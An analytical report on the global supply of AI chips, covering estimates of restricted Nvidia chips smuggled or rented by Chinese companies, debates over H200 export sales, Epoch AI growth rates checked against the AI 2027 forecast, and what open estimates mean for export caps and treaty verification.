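Documents that directly record restricted chips reaching China cover only a tiny part of these totals. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in six months of Chinese university purchasing records. It also identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in all. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only chips explicitly named in the records.

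### The gap in Malaysia's trade figures

Researchers can use trade statistics to look for smuggling without guessing a detection rate. The exporting and importing countries each record a shipment, so a large difference between their figures suggests that one set of records is incomplete. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI called the pattern "consistent with" more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips.

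At the value per chip in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100e. That would be well below the 660,000, but the two figures cannot be added together because the documented cases may already include some of the same chips.

Such gaps can have innocent explanations. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they sent the goods. If a factory in Malaysia sends a server to a distributor in Singapore, who sells it to China, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Malaysia makes many servers. TrendForce (2025) reports that the Taiwanese company Wiwynn has assembled server racks in Malaysia since 2023, and that Supermicro's new factory there can produce up to 5,000 racks a month.

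Goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may also be missing from Malaysia's export figures. Shipping costs and delays create further differences, but these are normally much too small to make one country's figure six times the other's. The gap is therefore good evidence that Malaysia's export figures omit a lot of servers bound for China. It is weaker evidence of how many contained restricted chips, because the category for servers can include machines without AI chips.

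Malaysian officials have found some smuggling. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reported that in October customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport intercepted 30 servers worth about $12.2 million that had been falsely declared as electric components. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reported that at least five seizures linked to the same network totaled over $25 million, which is less than 1% of the trade gap.

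Malaysia's official response has changed since early 2025, when its then trade minister rejected reports of smuggling through the country but promised tighter rules, according to *Customs Department Seizes RM52.9 Million In AI Chips At KLIA*. Nvidia said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of chip diversion", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*. That claim is now hard to defend because in November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte used serial numbers to trace a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia, as The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports. Gigabyte said it had obtained every export permit and a promise not to resell the rack. Malaysia's trade minister then urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers.

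The rack has a computing capacity of only about 180 H100e, but it is far stronger evidence of diversion than the trade gap because a serial number identifies a particular machine.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

ChinaTalk calls its estimate of rented capacity the most uncertain. Yet the top of that estimate's interval is only three times the bottom, compared with seven times for smuggling, so the interval is probably too narrow. ChinaTalk started with known projects, such as the data centre in Johor, Malaysia, where Oracle serves ByteDance, and multiplied the total to allow for unknown ones. It asked the four big American cloud companies how much capacity they rent to Chinese customers, and none would say.

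ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader disputed this, and at least one Chinese AI company reportedly got around this delay by carrying hard drives of data to Malaysia in suitcases and training its model there on rented servers.

Until November 2026, US rules generally allowed such rentals. A new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China and certain other countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). That is the capacity of about 750 H100s. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that file monthly reports.

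The bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At $40,000 per chip, that is 1.1 million to 1.6 million chips, or at least 2.7 million H100e if all were Blackwells. This suggests that Chinese demand for foreign data centres has grown well beyond ChinaTalk's figure of 1 million H100e. However, the forecast is of lost sales rather than rented chips, and Nvidia said that other customers would buy the chips.

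### The debate over H20 and H200 sales

The US government stopped unlicensed sales of the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including a 25% tariff, independent testing, and a cap on exports to China and Macau at 50% of the quantity sold to American customers.

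Both sides used estimates of Huawei's output. McGuire said the decision to allow H200 sales to China was partly a response to concerns that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor, which would make the controls less effective. He argued that Huawei was falling further behind, so the controls were working and the United States had no need to sell. He calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

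The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made a similar case against selling China the B30A, a proposed Blackwell chip. It argued that Chinese companies could not make enough chips to win foreign markets, and that Beijing would reserve part of its own market for them whatever the United States did. It therefore concluded that restricting exports was the best way to preserve the American lead in computing power in the short term.

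Supporters of sales were more concerned about where Chinese companies would buy chips in the long run. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. A strategist quoted in Sen's *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens* said restrictions could help Chinese chipmakers by giving them a larger captive market. This argument is about how fast Huawei would grow with and without American competition, so a low estimate of the company's current output does not refute it.

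The size of the American lead also depends on smuggling. By Epoch AI's estimates for 2026, Nvidia produces 26 times as much computing power as Huawei. If smugglers take as much to China as they did in 2025, a median estimate of about 480,000 H100 equivalents, the rest of Nvidia's output would be about 17 times China's supply. That ratio ranges from about 10 to 21 across the 90% interval for 2025 smuggling. Selling China 3 million H200s would lower it to about 4 or 5. This simple comparison leaves out all other chip designers and rented capacity, but it shows that large legal sales would matter more than the uncertainty about smuggling.

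Sales on that scale did not happen. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first chips in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) says that the US licences reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips per company but required most of them to stay outside mainland China. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* says that Washington approved ten buyers and that several large internet companies got about 10,000 chips each.

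On 17 November Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but had stopped shipping them. It did not explain the decision on its earnings call. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told CNBC that the company no longer ships the H200 anywhere, according to *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200*, an article on the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika. The halt may therefore partly reflect the end of an old product.

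Reuters also reported that 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved their import. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. At about $28,000 per chip, the $2.4 billion in revenue would cover only about 86,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost almost $17 billion. Nvidia could hardly have sold the rest earlier, since Kessler had said in July that few had arrived. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the chips as sold or the 600,000 figure is too high. This matters for any count of China's supply, because 600,000 H200s would more than double its legal imports.

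China's refusal to accept most of the chips supports the Institute for Progress's prediction that Beijing would protect its own chipmakers. It also weakens McGuire's view that the earlier refusal of H20s was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. But Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards for over $35 billion. These cards are less powerful, and US rules allow their sale to China. If Nvidia delivers them and companies use them for AI, counting only data-centre chips could leave out a large new part of China's legal supply.

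### Can a fivefold interval show whether the controls work?

The range of estimates for smuggled chips is too wide to judge enforcement. At the low end, 290,000 H100e, smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of the computing power inside China, and investigators would already have exposed most of the smuggling. At the high end, 1.6 million, they would make up more than half, and most smuggling would have gone undetected. Epoch AI says the evidence is not enough to determine which detection rate is right. If better enforcement halved smuggling next year, the estimate might not show it.

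The whole interval supports the claim that the controls have kept China's stock of chips small. China had about 7% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025 if 290,000 H100e were smuggled in, and about 14% if 1.6 million were. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China. If China had received the same share of the computing power Nvidia has sold since 2022, it would have 2.6 million to 3.3 million H100e of Nvidia chips. It has between 0.7 million and 2 million, counting both legal and smuggled chips. This comparison is rough, because China's share might have changed even without the controls.

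Black-market prices also suggest that smuggled chips are scarce, and this evidence does not depend on a detection rate. By late October 2026, a server with eight H200s reportedly sold in China for about $900,000, three times as much as a year earlier. Buyers would not pay that much if smuggled chips were plentiful. But Beijing's import restrictions also raise prices, so American controls are not the only cause.

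Including rented chips greatly weakens the case that export controls have reduced Chinese companies' computing power. They add between 600,000 and 1.8 million H100e, which brings the Nvidia capacity available to Chinese companies to between 1.3 million and 3.8 million. The upper end is more than China would have had if it had kept its old share of Nvidia's sales. The controls have probably kept many chips out of China, but the open data cannot show how much computing power they have kept from Chinese companies.

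## How fast is computing capacity growing, and can forecasters rely on the data?

The AI chips sold by the middle of 2026 had a combined computing power of roughly 32 million H100e, up from 20 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's January table, corrected for an error in its figures for Amazon's Trainium2 chips, gives about 12.2 million for the middle of 2025. Multiplying that by the 2.6-fold growth Epoch AI reports between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 gives the 32 million figure for 2026.

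Nvidia designed over 66% of the capacity sold by the end of 2025, and Google's TPUs made up about 18%. AMD, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon accounted for the rest. Nvidia's share seems to have barely changed since then. Its Blackwell chips made up half of the total by mid-2026, and its older chips, at about 5 million H100e, would add another 15%.

### Seven months or nine?

Epoch AI has published two growth rates that seem to disagree. In January 2026 it estimated that computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In October it estimated that the capacity sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

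The 3.3-fold and 2.5-fold annual growth rates both describe quarterly sales, but over different periods. The higher rate includes 2023, when sales rose roughly sixfold as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. One year of sixfold growth and two years of 2.5-fold growth multiply sales by 37.5, an average of just over 3.3-fold a year. The 2.5-fold rate is therefore the better guide to current growth.

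For the January estimate, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales:

ln(H100e sold in a quarter) = a + b × time in years.

Sales grow by a factor of e^b each year, so b is about 1.19 for 3.3-fold growth. The 90% interval for annual growth is 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold, equivalent to sales doubling every six to eight months.

A single line describes this history poorly. In a similar fit to Epoch AI's January table, sales are below the line in late 2022 and early 2023, above it for the next two years, and 23% below it by the third quarter of 2025. A forecast that extended the line from there would have started too high. The standard uncertainty interval for such a fit also assumes that each quarter's deviation from the line is independent of the last. These deviations come in long runs, so the interval is probably too narrow, and it leaves out the uncertainty in the chip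 numbers themselves.

Part of the measured growth comes from wider coverage, because AMD, Amazon and Huawei enter the dataset only in 2024. Epoch AI considers the effect minimal, since these companies made up less than 10% of production by the first quarter of 2024. That figure matches their share of all the computing power recorded up to then, but they accounted for about 25% of sales in that quarter. A fit to the January table gives growth of 3.9-fold a year with these companies and 3.6-fold without them. Including the incomplete quarters at both ends of the table lowers the 3.9-fold figure to 3.4-fold, so the published rate may include those quarters too.

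The growth rate matters far more to a forecast than small errors in the total. From 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, capacity would reach 146 million two years later at the low end of the growth interval (2.7-fold a year) and 336 million at the high end (4.1-fold). The Trainium2 correction removed about 5% of the total, which is less than three weeks' growth at the current rate.

### Sales in 2026

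Growth may have slowed further in 2026. Companies sold about 12 million H100e in the first half of the year, a little over twice as much as in the first half of 2025. These figures are rough because they come from subtracting rounded totals. Epoch AI also sees some signs of a slowdown but says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

New chip generations raise sales in jumps. As Nvidia increased its Blackwell shipments, total capacity sold rose by 43% between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, then by only 12% in the next quarter. Nvidia had not booked any sales of Rubin, its next generation, by the end of July 2026. A forecaster who measured growth just before or after a new generation arrived could easily mistake a temporary change in growth for a new trend.

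The same applies to the doubling of Google's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026. At 2 million H100e, they were about 2.5 times as large as a year earlier, in line with the overall trend. Almost all the growth over the year came from the switch to more powerful chips, since the number of TPUs rose only from about 781,000 to roughly 800,000.

Broadcom's AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in the quarter that ended around the end of July, according to TIKR's *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Just Locked In Broadcom's Q3 Earnings Through 2028*. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* gives the company's forecast for the next quarter as $21.7 billion, a 30% increase. Both figures include more than TPUs, so TPU shipments may not rise by the same percentage.

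Growth in computing power is the product of two other growth rates:

growth in computing power = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar.

Epoch AI calculates performance per dollar by dividing the combined performance of all chips sold in a quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount buyers paid for them. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* reports that performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023. If computing power is growing 2.5-fold a year, spending must be growing by about 70% a year. According to Epoch AI, hyperscalers have been increasing their capital spending at that rate.

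### The estimate from February 2025

In February 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, supplied 77% of that total at the time. The later figure of 3.3-fold is not evidence that growth sped up after February 2025, because the older estimate covered only Nvidia's chips, tracked the total instead of quarterly sales, and included several years before the surge of 2023.

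A forecast based on the old rate would have been somewhat too low. Nvidia's chips totaled about 4.7 million H100e at the end of 2024. Growth of 2.3-fold would have brought that to 10.8 million a year later, but the actual total was about 13 million.

### Testing AI 2027's forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI companies automate much of their own research within about two years. Its supplement *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that the world's AI computing capacity would grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027. Dean expected chip efficiency to improve 1.35-fold a year and chip production to grow 1.65-fold a year, with packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limiting production.

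| Date | Dean's figures (H100e) | Epoch AI's data (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 million | 1.6 million |
| End of 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.7 million |
| End of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| Middle of 2026 | 27 million (interpolated) | 32 million |
| End of 2026 | 40 million | – |
| End of 2027 | 100 million | – |

The starting points differ mainly because of older chips and TPUs. Dean estimated that Nvidia shipped 1.2 million H100e in 2023, close to the 1.1 million in Epoch AI's table. But Dean assumed that other companies, mostly Google, added another 800,000, while Epoch AI counts fewer than 200,000 H100e of TPUs for that year. Dean also included about 2 million H100e from before 2023, while Epoch AI's dataset, which begins in 2022, has only 0.3 million.

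The definitions make less difference. Dean converted chips to a common unit using total processing performance (TPP), which usually gives the same result as using 8-bit speed. Dean also left out chips with a TPP below 4,000. This cutoff excludes Nvidia's H20, Google's TPU v5e and Amazon's older chips, but together they account for less than 5% of Epoch AI's total for the end of 2025.

Computing capacity has grown faster than Dean expected. By mid-2026 it was about a fifth above the forecast, even though Epoch AI's count started lower. Capacity was 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If it grew 2.25-fold a year, it would reach 101 million by the end of 2027, almost exactly Dean's figure. Growth of 3.3-fold a year would bring it to 218 million, which is unlikely because the total grew only 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

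Extending recent sales gives a better projection. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year from their level in the first half of 2026, the total will reach about 128 million H100e by the end of 2027, or about 110 million if they grow only 2.1-fold. Dean's forecast of 100 million therefore looks slightly too low, but it was good for one made almost three years ahead. This is partly because it started from too high a total and assumed too little growth, and these errors partly cancelled out.

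The forecast was too low because spending grew faster than Dean expected. Dean expected companies to spend $600 billion on AI data centres in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that spending on AI chips and data centres would approach $1 trillion that year. The two totals may not cover exactly the same things, but buyers seem to have reached Dean's figure for 2027 about a year early.

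This result provides little evidence about the rest of AI 2027. Dean describes the section on chip production as "uncertain but informed", and says the later sections, on how companies would use the chips, depend far more on the scenario's rapid progress.

Other forecasts have misapplied the same data. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, August 2026) said that the world had about 20 million AI chips and that this number would double roughly every nine months, reaching about 200 million by the end of 2028. The nine-month doubling applies to the computing power sold each quarter, not to the number of chips in existence. For example, the computing power of Google's shipments grew 2.5-fold in a year with almost no increase in the number of TPUs.

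### The largest possible training run

Forecasters use capacity data to estimate how large a model developers could train:

operations = H100e × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds.

The largest data centre, Colossus 2, has the equivalent of about 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips, judging by Epoch AI's comparison with Huawei's site at Horinger. Running for 90 days at 40% of its peak 8-bit speed, it could perform about 7 × 10²⁷ operations. That is 14 times the approximately 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI lists. With 16-bit numbers, Colossus 2 could perform half as many operations in the same time.

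The world's stock of chips could in theory perform almost 30 times as much computation in the same period, but those chips are spread across many companies and sites. The size of the largest site is therefore a better guide to the largest training run than the world total. Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, found that the capacity of the largest data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Pilz and colleagues calculated that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 gigawatts of power by 2030 if earlier trends continued, about eight times the 1.1 gigawatts that Epoch AI estimated for Amazon's New Carlisle campus.

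The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the supply of chips, partly because developers have trained models for longer. Heffernan reports Epoch AI's estimates that since 2018 the number of chips per cluster has grown 1.7-fold a year, the length of training runs 1.5-fold and the speed of chips 1.4-fold. Training runs cannot keep lengthening at this rate for long. A three-month run would become a ten-month run after three years, and its chips and methods would be out of date by the time it finished. If runs stopped getting longer, the other two factors would increase training computation only 2.4-fold a year at those rates.

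### Computing power for running models

Developers also need chips to serve customers and run experiments, so no company can put all its chips into one training run. Epoch AI calculates that a developer with 1 million H100e could do dozens of GPT-4-size training runs at once if it had no users to serve.

Demand for tokens from AI models seems to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them, according to an analysis by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla reported in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Rental prices support this finding. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, although prices for existing chips should normally fall as newer, more efficient ones come onto the market.

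Forecasters need further assumptions to predict how many AI agents the world could run. Dean calculated that in late 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. The calculation depends on the model's size, on large gains in efficiency and on specialised chips that companies had not yet built. Forecasters can use sales data to check the number of chips assumed in such an estimate, but not the other assumptions.

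### How far can the leading developers grow?

OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. A developer can outgrow the world for as long as it can take chips from other users. The time it takes to go from one share of the world's capacity to another is

years = ln(later share ÷ current share) ÷ ln(developer's growth factor ÷ world's growth factor).

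Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing capacity, and their capacity grows fourfold a year while the world's triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80% within five. If global capacity grows only 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the year to mid-2026, they would reach 80% in just over three years. A slowdown in chip supply would therefore affect the leading developers sooner than the example suggests.

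OpenAI's plans are consistent with fast growth through 2027. It expects its power capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to the low double digits in 2027. At 12 gigawatts, with chips as efficient as Nvidia's GB200, OpenAI would have about 14.5 million H100e, just below the 15 million to 20 million that Dean expected a leading company to have by the end of 2027.

Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, their computing capacity can grow only as fast as the total supply. For it to quadruple each year, spending would then have to rise 2.7-fold a year, even if chips' performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year. Spending that started at $1 trillion would exceed $7 trillion after two years, or around 7% of the current world economy. Epoch AI argues that such growth would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated the economy. Otherwise the developers' growth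 would slow but not stop, since even constant spending would keep adding chips for years.

### What could slow the growth of supply?

Epoch AI considers HBM perhaps the tightest constraint as of late 2025. That December, an executive at the memory maker Micron called the gap between supply and demand the most significant in 25 years in the industry. The four big American designers already used most of the world's HBM and of TSMC's main packaging capacity in 2025, so they can't grow much by outbidding other users. Further growth depends on new factories and production lines.

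TSMC's packaging capacity grew about 1.9-fold in 2025, close to the yearly doubling Dean had assumed. Dean then lowered the expected growth to 1.65-fold because newer chips are harder to package. Larger chips also take up more of each wafer, so packaging capacity can double without doubling the number of chips.

Processor wafers could become the next bottleneck. AI chips used 10–12% of the most advanced wafers in 2025, so manufacturers could still shift capacity from phones and other products. But if AI companies doubled their use of these wafers every year while total capacity grew by 15%, they would need more than the entire supply by 2029. Dean expected wafer limits to slow growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to around 1.25-fold a year after 2027. If chip efficiency kept improving at the same rate, annual production of computing power would double about every 16 months.

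A shortage of electricity would be harder to see in the sales data. Chips waiting for power still count as sold, so forecasters who watch only sales could miss the start of a shortage. Heffernan estimates that energy efficiency improves about 1.34-fold a year, so if the computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year, their power demand grows about 1.9-fold. Dean allowed 15 gigawatts for all AI data centres at the end of 2025, half of Epoch AI's later estimate.

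Finance could slow growth sooner. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the combined capital spending of the five largest hyperscalers was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then need loans, new investors or their savings. Some suppliers already help arrange financing. CRN reports that Broadcom is working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion is for a 1-gigawatt project for Anthropic. At that price, 20 gigawatts would cost $700 billion.

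Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* describes demand from Anthropic for 5 gigawatts of chips in 2027 and another 10 in 2028. Anthropic hopes to install this much, but investors may not pay for all of it. Satariano and colleagues note that earlier building booms, including the railways and the dot-com bubble, led to downturns before most of the benefits arrived.

If companies stopped increasing their spending, capacity would keep growing, but more slowly. If spending had stopped growing in mid-2026 but performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, total capacity would still reach about 85 million H100e by the end of 2027. The projections of 110 million to 128 million therefore depend on companies continuing to raise their spending.

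### More computing power does not guarantee a better model

Many AI companies believe in scaling laws, the idea that models improve predictably with more data and computing power. But large differences in computing power can lead to fairly small differences in capability. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an Institute for Progress estimate that a 16-fold advantage in training computation would give American developers a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers recover roughly half of that through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one.

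This estimate also suggests that progress depends on more than computing power. At fivefold growth a year, the computation used for leading models rises less than sixfold in 13 months. If those 13 months of progress are worth as much as a 16-fold increase in computation, more than a third of the improvement must come from other sources, such as better algorithms and data. This share is approximate because the two rates come from different analyses.

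A company with more computing power does not always have more capable AI. Google DeepMind probably had more computing power than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but in May 2026 Epoch AI judged that Google DeepMind was behind both Anthropic and OpenAI in AI agents for programming.

Efficiency gains can matter much more than new chips. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Chip performance per dollar has risen only about 1.5-fold a year, so most of that fall must come from better models, better software and lower profit margins.

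## What could governments and treaty inspectors do with these data?

An open estimate is good enough for a decision if its likely error would not change that decision. A legislator who wants to know roughly how many data centres a law would cover can accept an error of 50%, but even 1% is too much for a treaty inspector who has to show that nobody is hiding a large cluster.

### Setting a threshold

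Many proposals for regulating AI apply only to clusters above a certain speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI or for ways to verify them, three of which specify such speeds. Aaron Scher and colleagues propose monitoring clusters of more than 16 H100s. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, would each require a licence for clusters above one speed and ban those above a speed a hundred times higher.

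Dividing the world's computing power in mid-2026, about 32 million H100e, by each threshold gives the largest number of clusters that could exceed it:

| Proposal | Threshold | H100s needed | Most clusters possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring | 16 H100s | 16 | 2 million |
| Miotti and colleagues, licence | 10¹⁷ operations per second | 50 | 630,000 |
| Aguirre, licence | 10¹⁸ operations per second | 500 | 63,000 |
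| Miotti and colleagues, ban | 10¹⁹ operations per second | 5,000 | 6,300 |
| Aguirre, ban | 10²⁰ operations per second | 50,000 | 630 |

The real numbers must be much lower, because many chips are in sites far above the threshold. Even so, the table shows which rules a small inspectorate could enforce, and a 20% error in the world total would not change that. The number format matters more, because the table is based on 8-bit operations, and with 16-bit operations it would take twice as many H100s to reach each speed limit.

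Growth also matters more than the error in the total. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the number of clusters that could exceed the same limit will rise from 630 in mid-2026 to about 1,600 a year later.

### The caps in the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped AI chip exports in units of computing power. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that 18 close allies faced no limits on purchases. China and other "countries of concern" remained largely cut off, and most other countries faced a cap.

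The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, wrote the caps in total processing performance (TPP), the unit used in earlier export rules. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limits set by BIS (2025) convert as follows:

| Buyer | Cap in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer without a licence, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| A country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
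| A country with a US agreement | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| An authorised company in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

BIS described the country cap as a limit on the "installed base", but planned to apply it by adding up the TPP of the chips it had licensed for each country since the start of 2025, rather than by counting installed chips. The total would have excluded chips exported earlier and orders small enough to need no licence. Authorised companies had their own caps, and BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that their chips did not count towards the country cap.

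Suppose a country had 15,000 H100s before 2025. During 2025 it imported another 45,000 under licence, ten universities bought 1,000 each without a licence, and an authorised company installed 100,000. The country would have 170,000 H100s, but BIS would count only 45,000 towards the cap of 50,000. An outsider who correctly estimated the total could easily mistake it for a large violation.

An open estimate would also have been too imprecise to check a country that was near its cap. Epoch AI's estimates are usually uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so an estimate above 75,000 H100s would indicate a violation, one below 33,000 would indicate compliance, and anything in between would be inconclusive. An estimate for a single country would be even less certain, because Epoch AI's ownership data do not show which country the chips are in.

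Open data would have been more useful for deciding how high the cap should be. At the end of 2024, 50,000 H100s were about 0.7% of the world's computing power. By the end of 2027, when the world total may reach 110 million to 128 million H100e, they would be about 0.04%. The cap would also allow fewer chips as they improved, for example only 20,000 of Nvidia's B200s. BIS planned to review the caps each year for the period after 2027, but a country that used its whole allowance in 2025 would have fallen steadily behind.

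Outsiders could also have checked some limits on large companies. Companies from the United States and its close allies could apply for a worldwide authorisation that allowed them to put up to 25% of their AI computing power outside those countries, but no more than 7% in any single country outside the group. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs at home. Google had roughly 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, so its 7% limit would be 350,000. A 10% error in that total would put the limit between 315,000 and 385,000, so satellite evidence of a 500,000-H100e Google site in one of the capped countries would have been a good reason to investigate.

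Authorised companies would have had to report their chips to BIS twice a year, site by site, including any they had lost, damaged or resold. For companies with a national authorisation, chips in those three categories would no longer have counted towards the cap. A dishonest company could therefore have reported working chips as broken to make room for more, and only an inspection would have exposed the false report.

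None of this happened, because the Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Associated Press' *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025) reported that the technology industry and other countries had complained about the rule. The new export rule of November 2026 has a much lower threshold, equivalent to about 750 H100s per data centre for Chinese customers, and open sales data are no help in checking it.

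### Firms, public investment and company statements

A government that wants to regulate AI developers above a certain computing capacity needs to know which ones exceed that threshold. Whether Epoch AI's estimates are precise enough for this depends on where the threshold is set. By its estimates for the end of 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were probably above 1 million H100e and SpaceXAI was below it. Anthropic and Meta could have been on either side, since their intervals include 1 million. A threshold of 500,000 would have included all five.

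The ranking of companies by chips owned is often more certain than their intervals suggest. Epoch AI points out that its ownership intervals combine uncertainty about Nvidia's total sales with uncertainty about each customer's share. If Nvidia sold more chips than estimated, all its customers probably have more, and their ranking stays the same. But a law based on ownership would not cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips.

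Governments planning public investment in computing capacity can usually accept an error of 10% or 20% in the world total. A government that wanted to own 1% of the world's capacity would have needed 320,000 H100e in mid-2026 and, if growth continued at the same rate, would need about 830,000 a year later. A 10% error in the total equals about five weeks of growth, which matters little for a project that takes years to build.

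Spending totals need more care, because Epoch AI gives no uncertainty intervals for them and they cover the chips but not the full cost of servers, networks and buildings. Governments also lack good figures for comparing their computing capacity with that of other governments, because companies own most of the projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI".

Open estimates can reveal a misleading company statement if the discrepancy is large. Epoch AI's estimate for Blackwells was accurate enough to show that Nvidia's total of 6 million could not mean whole chips, but not accurate enough to show whether the true number was 2.7 million or 3 million. A company could exaggerate by 10% or 15% without an outsider noticing, so a regulator who needs an exact number has to see the company's records. The regulator also has to specify what to count, because company totals may refer to dies, delivered chips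 or installed chips.

### Material accounting for chips

Treaty inspectors need much greater precision because they are looking for a small difference between large numbers. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with uranium and plutonium, and they address it with material accounting. The equivalent for chips is

chips unaccounted for = chips produced − chips declared − chips destroyed.

Suppose that companies had produced 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Governments declare 18 million and prove that another 0.5 million were destroyed, which leaves 1.5 million unaccounted for. If the production figure is an open estimate with an error of 10%, true production could be anywhere from 18 million to 22 million. The number unaccounted for could then be anywhere from −0.5 million to 3.5 million. The negative end means only that production was higher than the low estimate. The accounts would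 be consistent with no hidden chips or with as many as 35 hidden clusters of 100,000 H100e each.

The 10% error alone is 2 million H100e, equivalent to twenty clusters of 100,000 H100e each. Assuming a 10% error is not pessimistic, because some of Epoch AI's estimates were far from the companies' own figures.

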